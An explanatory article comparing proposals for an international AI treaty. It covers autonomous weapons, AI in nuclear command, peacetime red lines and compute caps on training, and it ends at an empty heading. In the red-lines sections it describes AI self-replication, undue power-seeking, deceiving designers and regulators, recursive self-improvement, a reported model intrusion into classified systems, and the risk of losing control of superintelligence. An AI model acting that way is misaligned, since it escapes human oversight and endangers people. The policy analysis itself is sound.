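# An AI Geneva Convention: proposals, precedents and enforcement without a world authority

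## The Geneva Conventions and arms control: two kinds of treaty

An "AI Geneva Convention" is a proposed treaty under which states would accept common limits on artificial intelligence. The name comes from the Geneva Conventions, four treaties of 1949 that protect the wounded, the shipwrecked, prisoners of war and civilians in armed conflict. No treaty of that name exists for AI, and the people who call for one want different things. Some want limits on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Others want to halt work towards superintelligence, AI that would far exceed humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The Geneva Conventions are a much better model for some of these aims than for others, because they regulate how people behave in war and leave weapons almost entirely to other treaties.

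### How a treaty binds

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets out the rules for making treaties, defines a treaty roughly as a written agreement between states under international law. Negotiators first settle the text. An international conference can adopt it by a two-thirds vote, unless the delegates choose another rule.

Signature comes next, and it usually commits a state only to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Even that duty ends once the state makes clear that it does not intend to join. A state consents to be bound by the terms when it ratifies the treaty. A state that did not sign can accede later, with the same legal effect as ratification. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that the delay between signature and ratification is meant to give governments time to seek approval at home and pass the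 laws that the treaty requires. A signatory may never ratify. The United States, Iran and Pakistan all signed Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, but none of them has ratified it.

Negotiators decide which ratifications a treaty needs before it enters into force. The 1977 supplements to the Geneva Conventions needed only two. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named states, and some have not ratified it, so it is still not in force thirty years later. A low threshold brings a treaty into force quickly, perhaps without the states that matter most, while requiring every state on a list lets any one of them block the treaty for everybody.

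Once a treaty is in force, its parties must carry it out in good faith and may not use domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. When joining, a state may narrow its obligations with a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes particular provisions, as long as it is compatible with the treaty's purpose. A treaty does not bind states that have not joined it, but the Vienna Convention recognizes that a treaty rule can also become customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined.

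The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2017) points out that only states can become parties to treaties such as the Geneva Conventions. A company that trains AI models therefore cannot ratify a treaty, and an AI treaty would apply to it mainly through the national laws of the state parties where it operates.

### Why no authority stands above states

Courts and police enforce a country's laws whether or not the offender agrees to them, but states have no comparable authority above them. The United Nations' founding treaty, the UN Charter, rests on the "sovereign equality" of its members. Every member has one vote in the General Assembly, but the Assembly can only discuss and make recommendations on questions of peace and armaments. The Security Council has far more formal power. If it finds a threat to peace, it may impose economic sanctions or take military action with forces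 that members supply, and all UN members have agreed to carry out its decisions.

The difficulty is that a decision of substance needs the votes of nine of the Security Council's fifteen members, and it fails if any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) votes against it. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force, so a permanent member can veto such measures against itself. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, both have that right.

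On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an American draft resolution that would have kept a panel of UN experts monitoring sanctions on Iran for another year. Eleven members had voted in favour (Lederer, 2026, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*). The sanctions themselves stayed in force. Since 2022 the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of any veto, and it did so on 1 October, but its debate cannot override the veto (Global Issues, 2026, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*).

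On 30 October, Russia vetoed an American draft resolution on the disputed territory of Western Sahara, and a rival Russian draft failed for lack of votes. With neither text adopted, a peacekeeping mission that had lasted 35 years lost its mandate, Lederer (2026) reported in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*.

The UN Security Council can put heavy pressure on a state that no permanent member chooses to protect, but it cannot enforce an AI treaty whose most important parties hold the veto. Such a treaty would have to work by other means, as the Geneva Conventions and most arms control treaties do.

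### From 1864 to the Additional Protocols

Armies observed some limits on warfare for centuries, but until 1864 these were mostly unwritten customs, as the ICRC notes in *Treaties and customary law*. The change began with Henry Dunant, a Swiss businessman who in 1859 found thousands of wounded men without care on the battlefield of Solferino in northern Italy. In an 1862 book he proposed a permanent relief agency and a treaty recognising its neutrality. He helped found the Red Cross the next year. In August 1864 delegates from sixteen countries met in Geneva, and twelve states signed the first Geneva Convention, which covered sick and wounded soldiers in the field.

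Governments widened the protection in stages, generally after a war had exposed a gap. They revised the 1864 text in 1906 and added a convention on prisoners of war in 1929. In 1949, after the Second World War, they replaced the whole set with four conventions. The First covers wounded and sick soldiers on land; the Second covers the wounded, sick and shipwrecked at sea; the Third covers prisoners of war; and the Fourth covers civilians. The Fourth had no predecessor among the earlier Geneva Conventions. All four share an article that sets minimum standards for civil wars. Two Additional Protocols followed in 1977, by which time most wars were internal. Protocol I develops the rules for wars between states, and Protocol II develops those for internal conflicts.

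The four Conventions have 196 state parties, including every member of the UN. They are the most widely ratified treaties, according to the Cleveland Experts Meetings' *White Paper on The Need to Strengthen International Humanitarian Law*, which thirty specialists wrote after meetings in late 2024. Protocol I has 175 parties and Protocol II has 170. The United States is not a party to Protocol I.

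### Conduct in war and limits on weapons

The Geneva Conventions belong to international humanitarian law, also called the law of war, which limits how people fight. Its rules apply equally to attacker and defender, regardless of who wins. Arms control, by contrast, consists of agreed limits on developing, possessing, deploying or using weapons. Much of it applies in peacetime, so a state at peace with all its neighbours can still breach an arms control treaty by stockpiling banned weapons.

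The two kinds of treaty also require different sacrifices. A commander who spares a field hospital rarely loses the battle as a result, and has some reason to hope the enemy will do the same. A government that gives up a whole class of weapon might lose the next war if its rival secretly keeps some. So it will want to know what the rival has, both before it disarms and for as long as the treaty lasts.

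The 1949 Geneva Conventions ban no class of weapon. Governments argued over whether Geneva law should outlaw aerial bombing, nuclear weapons and starvation, but could not agree. A separate treaty, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, bans the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war, though people often credit the Conventions with banning poison gas. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), another separate treaty, dates from 1980 and restricts or prohibits particular weapons such as landmines, incendiary devices and blinding lasers. Even specialists confuse these treaties. *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022), refers to the CCW as though it were one of the Geneva Conventions.

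The CCW shows that the two kinds of treaty overlap somewhat. Its limits on weapons grew out of humanitarian concerns, as did the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles below 400 grams after a Russian engineer invented a musket ball that burst inside the body. Additional Protocol I also partly applies in peacetime. It prohibits weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, and its Article 36 requires each state party that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use. But each state carries out that review itself and may build any number of the weapons that pass.

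A more useful way to sort the rules is by the moment at which a state breaks them:

- **Use.** The 1925 Geneva Protocol forbids employing gas in war. A state can keep this rule with its depots full.
- **Possession.** The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 obliges state parties to destroy their chemical weapons, so a full depot is a breach even if nobody ever fires a shell. (The same treaty also forbids use and development.)
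- **Development.** The test-ban treaty forbids nuclear test explosions. It leaves existing warheads where they are and aims at the experiment by which a state learns whether a new design works.

A rule on use may come too late if a single use is catastrophic. A rule on development can prevent the danger, but it has to restrain laboratories and factories in peacetime, when there are no victims and the people working there may have good reasons for their work.

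### A targeting system, a stockpile and a training run

The Geneva model best fits an army's use of AI to pick out targets in battle, because the law already covers it. States broadly agree that humanitarian law applies whatever the technology, according to the Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025). An attacker must distinguish military targets from civilians, refrain from attacks where the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and take precautions to limit that harm. These duties fall on states, parties to a conflict and individual people, not on the machine, so the people who launch a strike are still responsible for it if the software wrongly marks an apartment block as a command post.

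A machine-learning system may behave unpredictably in unfamiliar surroundings, and it may be hard to tell who was at fault. A new treaty could settle how much human judgement an attack requires. It would add detail to law that armies already teach, and it would still regulate conduct in war.

Russell imagines an autonomous quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish, carrying three grams of explosive, enough to kill a person at close range. A standard shipping container could hold a million of them, and an attacker could launch them all at once because none needs a human supervisor. Stockpiling these drones does not breach the Geneva Conventions, but it endangers neighbouring states even before any are used, and gives those states good reason to build stockpiles of their own.

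The debate over these weapons has often mixed humanitarian law with arms control. In 2013 the advocacy group Human Rights Watch invited Russell to join a campaign that warned that a robot might mistake a child with a toy gun for a soldier. That is an argument from humanitarian law, and the American and British delegations in Geneva have answered that automation can make attacks more precise and so reduce the risk to civilians. Russell came to regard the emphasis on accidental targeting as a strategic mistake. He worries that a small group could use these weapons to kill on the scale of a weapon of mass destruction, and could choose its victims by age or ethnicity. More precise targeting would not remove that danger and may well increase it. Humanitarian law would condemn such a massacre, but only a limit on possession would keep the group from having the means to commit it. The Geneva Conventions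 contain no such limit, so the precedents have to come from arms control.

Training a frontier model is even further from what the Geneva Conventions cover. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A developer, usually a private company, trains such a model by running an enormous number of calculations on data in data centres. This requires no armed conflict, enemy or weapon. The Cleveland Experts Meetings stressed that AI systems can be part of new weapons or methods of warfare and so fall under the duty of review in Article 36. But that duty begins only when a state studies, develops or acquires something for war, so a general-purpose model that a company trains for paying customers would ordinarily fall outside it until an army considered using it.

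People who want to halt work on superintelligence fear that humans could lose control of such a system, which might happen without anyone deciding to attack. A rule on use would then be of little help, so the limit would have to apply to development. That makes the test-ban treaty a closer precedent than the 1949 Geneva Conventions, though the resemblance is only partial. A ban on nuclear tests has almost no effect on civilian life, whereas a limit on training would require governments to prevent some of their most valuable companies, in peacetime, from making a product that hospitals, schools and armies could all use.

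## What an AI Geneva Convention would forbid: the proposals compared

People who call for an AI Geneva Convention disagree about what it should forbid. Some would limit how armies use AI in war. Others want red lines, meaning AI uses or behaviours that states would forbid everywhere, in peace and war. A third group would ban training models above a certain size, whatever their purpose. Most proposals are appeals or reports rather than treaty texts, and many leave open who would check compliance and what would happen to a state that cheated.

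### Weapons that select their own targets

In May 2021 the ICRC recommended a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. The ban would cover weapons whose effects the user cannot adequately understand, predict and explain, and weapons designed or used to attack people. Armies could use other autonomous weapons only against certain targets, such as objects that are military by nature, and would have to keep them away from civilians. They would also have to limit how long, over what area and on what scale the weapons operate. A person would have to supervise each weapon and be able to switch it off in time.

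A warship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles would probably meet those conditions, because it attacks objects, usually far from civilians, and the crew can turn it off. Russell's hypothetical tiny quadcopter would hunt people, so the ICRC's treaty would ban it. If negotiators extended the ban to possession, storing such drones would also breach the treaty.

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked states in July 2023 to conclude a two-tier treaty by 2026, and he and the ICRC's president repeated the appeal together that October. But his proposed ban is narrower than the ICRC's, covering only lethal autonomous weapons that work without human control or oversight and that cannot comply with humanitarian law. A manufacturer could argue that its drone kills only enemy soldiers and does so under an officer's supervision, which might keep it legal under Guterres's wording.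 The ICRC's wording would still ban the drone because it targets people. Governments that support "the two-tier approach" could therefore disagree about which weapons to ban.

Neither version sets a numerical threshold between legal and illegal weapons, and neither creates an inspectorate. States would apply the rules through their own weapons reviews, military discipline and courts, as they do with most of humanitarian law.

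The Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that ministers and UN officials at a New York forum called for negotiations to begin in November 2026. The institute, an advocacy group, cosponsored the forum with six governments and the ICRC. Instead of starting negotiations, governments gave themselves two more years to suggest rules, which may be optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

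Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the Irish broadcaster RTÉ in April 2024 that "things like the Geneva Convention" might eventually come for battle robots, but that "we'll have to have very nasty things happen first", as with chemical weapons (*Godfather of AI warns of 'battle robots' of the future*). He expects such robots to make it easier for rich countries to attack poor ones. He discussed the danger of an AI takeover separately and put its probability at 10% to 20%.

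The history of the Geneva Conventions mostly fits Hinton's prediction, and so does the 1925 ban on using gas, which followed the gas attacks of the First World War. But past treaties do not show that states are unable to act earlier, and Hinton has become less sure about the weapons. In June 2026 he told NBC News that the war in Ukraine had made the question "more complicated than I used to think", as Çıtak (2026) reported in *Geoffrey Hinton rethinks AI's role in warfare after Ukraine conflict*. Drones, some of them AI-enabled, have played a large part in Ukraine's defence. It would be hard to persuade an invaded country to give up such weapons, especially if the invader kept its own.

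### AI in nuclear command

In July 2026, more than 200 people, including Nobel laureates, scientists, policymakers and religious leaders, met at a Vatican estate and adopted the Rome Declaration, which binds no state. The text, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), rejects any automated system that makes the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It also calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems, to preserve "meaningful human control".

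The word "reckless" is vague. The treaty would clearly ban a machine that fires missiles without human authorization. It is harder to say whether it would ban software that reads radar and satellite data and alerts a president to an attack, with six minutes to respond. The president still decides, but relies almost entirely on information from the machine. The declaration warns that AI in nuclear systems can leave little time for human judgement, so its supporters presumably want the treaty to cover such software. A nuclear-armed state could reply that it has integrated AI carefully, and the declaration gives no test for checking that claim. It also names no body to verify compliance with the treaty and no penalty for a breach. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* points out that the Nobel laureates' 2025 declaration in Chicago contained more specific proposals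 for human control.

This rule is meant to prevent nuclear war, but a state would break it in peacetime, on the day it connected the system. Inspectors would have to examine some of the most secret equipment any government owns, so the lack of a body to check compliance is a more serious problem here than for a rule about conduct on a battlefield.

### Red lines in peacetime

The best-known attempt to apply the Geneva name to peacetime technology was about cyberattacks, not AI. In February 2017 Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, proposed a Digital Geneva Convention at a security conference in San Francisco. The Fourth Geneva Convention protects civilians in war, and Smith wanted governments to promise them protection from state cyberattacks in peacetime. States would not attack technology companies, private businesses or critical infrastructure. They would report software flaws to the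 companies that could fix them, rather than hoard or sell them, and they would limit the development and spread of cyberweapons. An independent organisation, which Smith compared to the International Atomic Energy Agency, would investigate attacks and publish the evidence of who was behind them, with public exposure as the main penalty.

Governments never negotiated such a treaty, and the measures that followed were voluntary. In April 2018 Microsoft and 33 other companies signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, promising not to help governments attack innocent citizens and businesses. That November France launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, a non-binding statement of principles. The United States, Russia and China were not among its first supporters. The CyberPeace Institute, a private body with Microsoft among its funders, opened in Geneva in 2019. None of these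 measures bound the governments that carry out cyberattacks. An AI company that proposes a treaty today is in the same position as Smith was. It can restrain itself, but it cannot ratify a treaty, and the states it hopes to restrain may value the capability the treaty would restrict.

Scientists have since tried to draw red lines around the AI systems themselves. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, produced a list in Beijing in March 2024. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, no AI system should:

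- have the means to replicate or upgrade itself unless a human expressly approves and helps;
- take actions to increase its power and influence unduly;
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons;
- be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or comparable harm.

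A further line covers deception: no system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the others.

Some of these red lines prohibit actions, while others prohibit capabilities. A rule against taking power is broken when a system acts, but a rule against being able to launch a cyberattack is broken as soon as the ability exists, even if the developer never releases or uses the model. AI may already have crossed that line. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) quotes the head of the US National Security Agency, General Joshua Rudd, as confirming that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The quotation doesn't show how much of this the model did on its own. But if the ability is there, a treaty with this red line would have to make its parties withdraw an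 existing model, which is much harder to ask than not building one.

To enforce their proposals, the Beijing scientists wanted each government to register models and training runs above certain thresholds. They also wanted access to world markets to depend on an international audit of each country's rules, so a country with lax rules would lose customers. That penalty would hurt an exporter far more than a state that trains models for its own army.

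In September 2025 more than 200 former heads of state, diplomats, Nobel laureates, scientists and AI leaders signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. It asks governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to back them with robust enforcement. Examples include bans on AI that impersonates a human being or replicates itself, according to The Verge's *A 'global call for AI red lines' sounds the alarm*. Hinton signed, as did an OpenAI co-founder and Anthropic's head of information security. The call leaves governments to choose the lines, the inspectors and the penalties, which probably helped it attract so many signatures. With less than a month left before the deadline, governments have not reached such an agreement.

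The *Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks* is a report by the Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, not an agreement between states. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), which helped to launch it on 6 July 2026, notes in *The essential convergence* (2026) that the views are the authors' own. The GCSP describes the aim as a practical framework for cooperation "before a major crisis compels action", whereas Hinton expects cooperation to come only after a crisis. The launch drew on lessons from humanitarian law, arms control, the landmine ban and the protection of the ozone layer, according to ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026). The report sorts extreme AI risks into four categories, which ICT4Peace says have begun to appear in policy frameworks and scientific warnings worldwide.

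GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* argues mainly that rival governments already worry about the same catastrophes. As evidence, it cites frameworks for frontier risks published by China and the United Arab Emirates, laws passed by Brazil and South Korea, and guidance issued by the European Union and India. In May 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

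This is evidence of shared concern, but it is weaker evidence that countries would agree to a treaty. A government gives up very little to a rival by passing a national law, because the law binds the country's own companies and parliament can repeal it. The protocol Bessent described is aimed at third parties. The United States and China could both want to keep powerful models from terrorists and still refuse any limit on the models they build themselves.

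The phrase "Geneva Convention for AI" also appears in an article by Chavali, Johnson and Denning in *Ubiquity*, a magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. They compare the rules emerging in the European Union, the United States, China, India and Canada, and find a patchwork that reflects different views on how far the state should control the market. They want cross-border rules and global principles such as transparency, accountability and professional oversight. The abstract lists no forbidden acts, thresholds or penalties. Their proposal is closer to harmonised regulation than to the Geneva Conventions, which get their force from specific duties, such as collecting the wounded or letting prisoners write home.

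The red line on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design still better ones, has attracted particular attention in 2026. Under the Beijing wording, no system could improve itself without human approval and assistance. Under the more permissive Rome Declaration, nobody should start a *fully automated* process without the means to monitor it and, if needed, halt it. A company that fully automated the process but could monitor and halt it would therefore satisfy the Rome rule but break the Beijing rule. *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), a response to a joint statement by heads of state on control of frontier AI, called for immediate limits on the practice. Unlike a ban on impersonating people, a rule of this kind would restrict research inside a laboratory, which brings it close to the proposals that limit development.

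### Limits on training

These proposals mostly rely on training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early proposal by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, used this measure for a moratorium that drew on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. More detailed drafts have since replaced it.

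The most complete proposal came in November 2025 from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer would need approval for a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and officials would monitor the run. Anyone could train a model below 10²² FLOP without approval.

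Many existing models were trained with more computation than the ban would allow. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its R1 model with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could go on using such models, but nobody could train a new one at that scale. The authors concede that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. They chose a low limit because they think one set too high would do far more harm than one set too low.

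MIRI had already written treaty articles to accompany *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* has the same limit of 10²⁴ and adds one of 10²³ for post-training, the further training of a finished model. Without the second limit, a developer could take an existing model and continue training it. The draft also treats all training of models that predate the treaty as post-training.

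Both drafts would move AI chips into monitored facilities if they belong to a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Under the *Tentative Draft*, countries would have 120 days to find and consolidate all such clusters. Chips that work together over a network would count as one cluster, even if they were in different buildings.

A little arithmetic shows how the chip limit and the training limits fit together. The *Tentative Draft* rates an H100 at 990 trillion operations a second, so 16 of them manage about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. At that rate:

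- 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 63 million seconds, or two years;
- 10²³ FLOP takes about 73 days;
- 10²² FLOP takes about a week.

In practice, training leaves much of a chip's capacity unused, and at half speed all these times double. The owner of a small, unmonitored cluster would then need two to four years to break the main ban, so leaving such clusters unmonitored is fairly safe. But the owner could pass 10²², the threshold for compulsory approval, within a week or two, and could exceed the post-training limit in a few months. For small clusters, both of these rules would depend heavily on honest reporting.

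Compute limits also become less effective as algorithms improve. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP some years from now could be much more capable than one trained with the same amount today. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. This is the most intrusive part of their plan. Chips are expensive and made in a few factories, but a better training method may fit on a page, and a researcher trying to make medical software cheaper to train might find one by accident.

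The two drafts differ on who would be in charge. The *Tentative Draft* sets up an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-member council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no veto, so a majority could order an inspection in China or the United States over that country's objection. Scher and colleagues start with a council of just those two countries, which could admit others later. They argue that the two are essential to any deal and that a small council can change the rules quickly. China and the United States seem more likely to accept this version, but every other country would have to live under limits set by two rivals. Those limits would be backed by export controls, sanctions, visa bans and, as a last resort, action to disrupt a forbidden project.

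Scher and colleagues acknowledge the drawbacks of their agreement. The world would forgo useful AI, industry and financial markets would lose money, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and the controls might help authoritarian governments. They also say that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist. Their case depends on the size of the risk. Readers who agree with them that even a 10% chance of extinction is intolerable may find these drawbacks modest, but they will seem very large to anyone who thinks the chance is far smaller or that a halt would not reduce it much.

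Miotti, who now runs the campaign group ControlAI, made a simpler proposal in June 2026. He wants the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and then build an agreement under which each country stops anyone on its territory from developing it. Members would follow a "trust but verify" approach and respond to outsiders with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation. Miotti gives no compute threshold. He thinks monitoring is possible because the most advanced chips depend on a handful of companies, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, ASML in the Netherlands and Nvidia in the United States. But he thinks it may stop being possible as hardware and algorithms improve.

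Some politicians now take a similar position. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that Britain should ban superintelligence domestically and then build a coalition of states. US Senator Bernie Sanders has called for an immediate pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence. His planned legislation would direct the US government to work with other countries to prevent superintelligence worldwide, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

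Browne and Miotti both say that no state has an interest in a technology that nobody can control. That is surely right, but it is not enough to secure a treaty. Governments that agree on it may still disagree about whether the next model is such a technology, and a government that believes it can control the model has a strong motive to build it first.

Another problem with banning superintelligence itself is that nobody can safely test for a breach. The *Tentative Draft* defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, and an inspector cannot wait for that to happen before finding a breach. MIRI's proposal addresses this by banning large training runs well below the point of danger. Miotti's version is easier for a politician to endorse, but it would need a similar limit before it could work as a treaty, and there would be disagreement over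 where to set it.

Hinton's prediction is a particular problem for this camp. A massacre by autonomous weapons could shock governments into a treaty and would leave most of the world alive, but those who fear superintelligence do not expect a second chance. Miotti's next article, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), urges governments to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

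### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | What states would forbid | Threshold | Parties | Checks and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-tier treaty: ICRC (2021), Guterres (2023) | Some autonomous weapons outright; conditions on the rest | Predictability, type of target, human control | All states | National reviews and courts; no inspectorate |
| Rome Declaration: Global Nobel Laureates Assembly (July 2026) | "Reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command | Loss of meaningful human control | Mainly nuclear-armed states | None named |
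| Digital Geneva Convention: Brad Smith (2017) | Peacetime cyberattacks on civilians, companies and infrastructure | None | All states | Independent investigators; public exposure |
| Beijing red lines: IDAIS (March 2024) | Self-replication, power seeking, help with weapons, cyberattacks, deception | What a system does or could do | All states | Registration and international audit; loss of market access |
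| Global Call for AI Red Lines (September 2025) | Lines for governments to choose, such as impersonation and self-replication | For governments to settle | All states | For governments to design |
| Global Compact: Strategic Foresight Group (July 2026) | Common ground on extreme AI risks, rather than a single ban | Four categories of risk | States, including rival powers | Framework for cooperation |
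| "Geneva Convention for AI": Chavali and colleagues | No particular act; shared principles | None | All states | None named |
| MIRI agreement: Scher and colleagues (November 2025) | Large training runs, unmonitored chip clusters, some research | 10²⁴ FLOP; 16 H100s | Coalition led by the US and China | Council and technical body; sanctions, visa bans, disruption |
| Ban on superintelligence: Miotti (June 2026) | Development of superintelligence | None given | Coalition of states | "Trust but verify"; export controls, sanctions |

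### A hospital model above the limit

Suppose a health ministry trains a model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times the MIRI limit. Hospitals will use it to read scans, plan treatments and answer patients' questions. The army is not involved.

A treaty on conduct in war would not apply to the model unless the army later adapted it. The model also has nothing to do with nuclear command, so rules on nuclear command would allow the ministry to train one a thousand times larger.

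Under a red-lines treaty the amount of compute would not matter either, but the ministry could still break the treaty. A model capable enough in biology to help design a drug may also be able to help design a pathogen, and the Beijing line on weapons applies whatever the developer's intentions. The ministry might learn that it had broken the treaty only after training and testing the model, by which point somebody could steal it. A narrower line, such as the one against impersonating humans, would be easier to follow. The hospital's telephone assistant would have to say that it is a machine.

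Miotti's ban would probably allow the project, since a medical model of this size is nowhere near superintelligence. But the ministry of a less trusted country could make the same claim about a much larger model, and other governments would have no agreed figure to check it against.

The MIRI agreement would forbid the training run whatever its purpose. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledges that it is hard to tell benign AI from dangerous AI, and a compute limit avoids the need to do so. The *Tentative Draft* also presumes that any unauthorised run over the limit aims at superintelligence, so the ministry could not defend itself by citing the benefit to patients. It could apply for an exemption beforehand, and the draft mentions medical technology as a possible ground for one. Approval would require a two-thirds vote of the 15-member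 council, so any six members could block a rival's application.

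## Reaching agreement: consensus forums, coalitions and great-power deals

A proposal binds nobody until states negotiate a text and join it, which they can do in broadly three ways. All interested states can meet in one forum and decide by consensus. A group of willing states can write a treaty that others may choose to join. Or the leading powers can agree on terms among themselves and then invite others to join.

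A consensus forum attracts a wide membership, but the least willing state more or less sets the treaty's content. A coalition can write strong rules, but the states that own most of the weapons usually don't join. A great-power deal includes the states that matter most, though it goes only as far as they want, and all other states can only accept or reject the terms.

### Thirteen years of talks in Geneva

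Autonomous weapons first came up in the UN Human Rights Council. In 2013 the parties to the CCW took over the subject, and in 2016 they created a Group of Governmental Experts to study it. The CCW was an attractive forum because its parties, now 128, include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel, so any rule it produced would start with the consent of the main military powers. The parties endorsed eleven guiding principles in 2019. Two years later their review conference, which usually meets every five years, promised only to "intensify" the work, and the ICRC called the result a missed opportunity.

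In 2023 the parties asked the experts for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) quotes this mandate and reports the results. Because the mandate left the instrument's nature open, governments that wanted a treaty and governments that wanted guidelines could work on the same document. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, drafted a "rolling text" and revised it after each round. In September 2025, 42 states declared the text a sufficient basis for starting negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did.

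The group's last session nearly failed. Most delegations supported the draft, but the United States and Russia proposed late changes and deletions, according to *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026). The United States also formally approached at least six governments to win support for its position. One diplomat took this as a sign that the Americans did want an agreed text.

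On 4 September 2026 the group adopted its non-binding report by consensus. The agreed elements describe what makes a weapon autonomous and lethal, and confirm that humanitarian law applies to such weapons. They require control and human judgement for compliance with that law, and include measures to reduce risk and keep people accountable.

The late bargaining left gaps. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Panama's delegate regretted the loss of guidance on how soldiers should exercise judgement and control in practice, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. France listed other unresolved questions, such as when a modified weapon needs a new legal review and how far a system may change the limits of its own mission. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*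 (2026) still judged the report a sufficient basis for negotiations.

### The arguments for and against binding rules

At the preparatory meeting, governments drew very different conclusions from the report they had all just adopted.

The American delegate praised it, especially its description of these weapons, but asked for more time because the experts still had to work out how existing humanitarian law applies to the weapons and when states should review modified systems. The United States wanted a multi-year mandate, subgroups for legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges in which states would explain their own practice. Le Poidevin reports that the United States would rather have something like guidelines than a treaty, because humanitarian law already governs the conduct of war. Russia, India and Turkey support that position.

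Russia's delegate went further and saw no convincing argument for any preventive ban or restriction. Russia argued that autonomous weapons have advantages that can reduce the harm humanitarian law is concerned with. It accepted that humans must control the weapons but wanted each state to decide how. According to the legal news service Jurist, Russia also pointed in November to an earlier paper in which it had argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

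India's delegate had somewhat different worries, that new rules would stigmatise a developing technology or impede legitimate research and peaceful uses. The delegate also pointed out that states face different security conditions. India has two nuclear-armed neighbours and may well see less room for restraint than Ireland does.

These arguments have some force, because a definition that diplomats fix in 2027 could miss the weapons of 2035 or accidentally cover a ship's missile defences, which hardly anyone wants to ban. But if existing law is clear enough to make a treaty unnecessary, as the United States argues, it is strange that experts need several more years to establish how it applies. The United States would presumably reply that a state can clarify old rules without accepting new prohibitions, and that guidelines are easier to revise than a treaty.

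Austria, one of the treaty's main supporters, feared that without common rules each state would interpret the law for itself in the meantime, which is roughly what Russia wants for human control. The Austrian delegate also doubted that another round of discussion would settle questions that the experts had failed to settle in ten years. Many of the treaty's supporters also make the more basic point that the drafters of the existing laws of war were not thinking about machines that choose targets.

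China and the United Kingdom stood between the two camps. China welcomed the report, supported developing rules within the CCW and asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone. Such rules may restrict China little. Its 2022 working paper called weapons "unacceptable" only if they combined several extreme features, including being impossible to stop once started and killing indiscriminately, and few armies would want weapons like that. The British delegate praised the CCW at length and asked for a mandate with broad support, but did not ask for a treaty.

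### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

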